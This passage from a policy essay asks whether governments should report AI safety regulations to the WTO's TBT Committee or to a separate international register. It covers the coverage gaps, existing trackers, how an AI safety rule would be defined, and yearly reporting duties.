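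The main objection is that the TBT Agreement does not cover services or company commitments. Voluntary notifications would fill this gap only when governments chose to send them, and amending the treaty would need consensus, which members have failed to reach even on milder reforms. AI notifications would also be hard to find among the thousands that members file. TBT notifications accounted for 55% of all WTO notifications in 2025, according to a WTO account in Business and Maritime West Africa. Adding a label for AI rules to the database would be a simple way to make them easy to find.

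Trade ministries are also the wrong readers for many of these rules. Wolfe's work on food safety suggests that governments report more when the officials who write the rules also use other countries' reports. Few AI safety officials attend the TBT Committee.

### The case for a separate register

A register of AI safety rules could cover laws on services, duties on developers, voluntary commitments and repeals, whatever their effect on trade. It could also go to people who would use it, such as the staff of the network of AI safety institutes that ten governments set up in 2024. They could ask whether a rule would catch a dangerous model and compare countries' definitions of an incident, which differ widely.

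The strongest objection to a new duty to notify AI regulations is that independent trackers already do part of the work. Digital Policy Alert recorded the declaration that 87 countries endorsed in New Delhi in February 2026, a voluntary text that no government had to notify to the TBT Committee. If a tracker can find every published law, a government's report adds little. But a tracker cannot give other governments time to comment on a draft or require a ministry to answer questions about it. It also cannot find unpublished rules, although a government that keeps a rule secret may leave it out of its report too.

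A register would need its own definition of an AI safety rule. Covering every law that mentions AI would fill the register with education strategies and research budgets, while covering only laws on frontier models would omit rules on medical devices and power grids. Governments could argue about the definition for years, as they have about the word "specific" in the subsidy rules. A short list of triggers would leave less room for argument. For example, the register could cover any measure that sets a compute threshold, requires testing before release, or requires companies to report incidents.

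Officials who already file late will also resent a second form. Governments could avoid most of the extra work by filling in one form and sending it to the register and, if the rule is a product rule, to the TBT Committee. The EU already uses a single procedure, under Directive 2015/1535, for both products and online services. Italy used it to send its draft AI law to the European Commission in 2024, and the Commission asked for changes before the Italian parliament adopted the law.

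The body running the register could also ask each government for a yearly list of its AI safety rules in force, or a nil report if it has none. The list would have a due date, so anyone could see which governments had not filed. Comparing one year's list with the next would reveal any rule that a government had dropped without announcing it. The lists should include voluntary commitments too, because otherwise the American list would omit the accord under which the largest US AI companies agreed to hire outside auditors.
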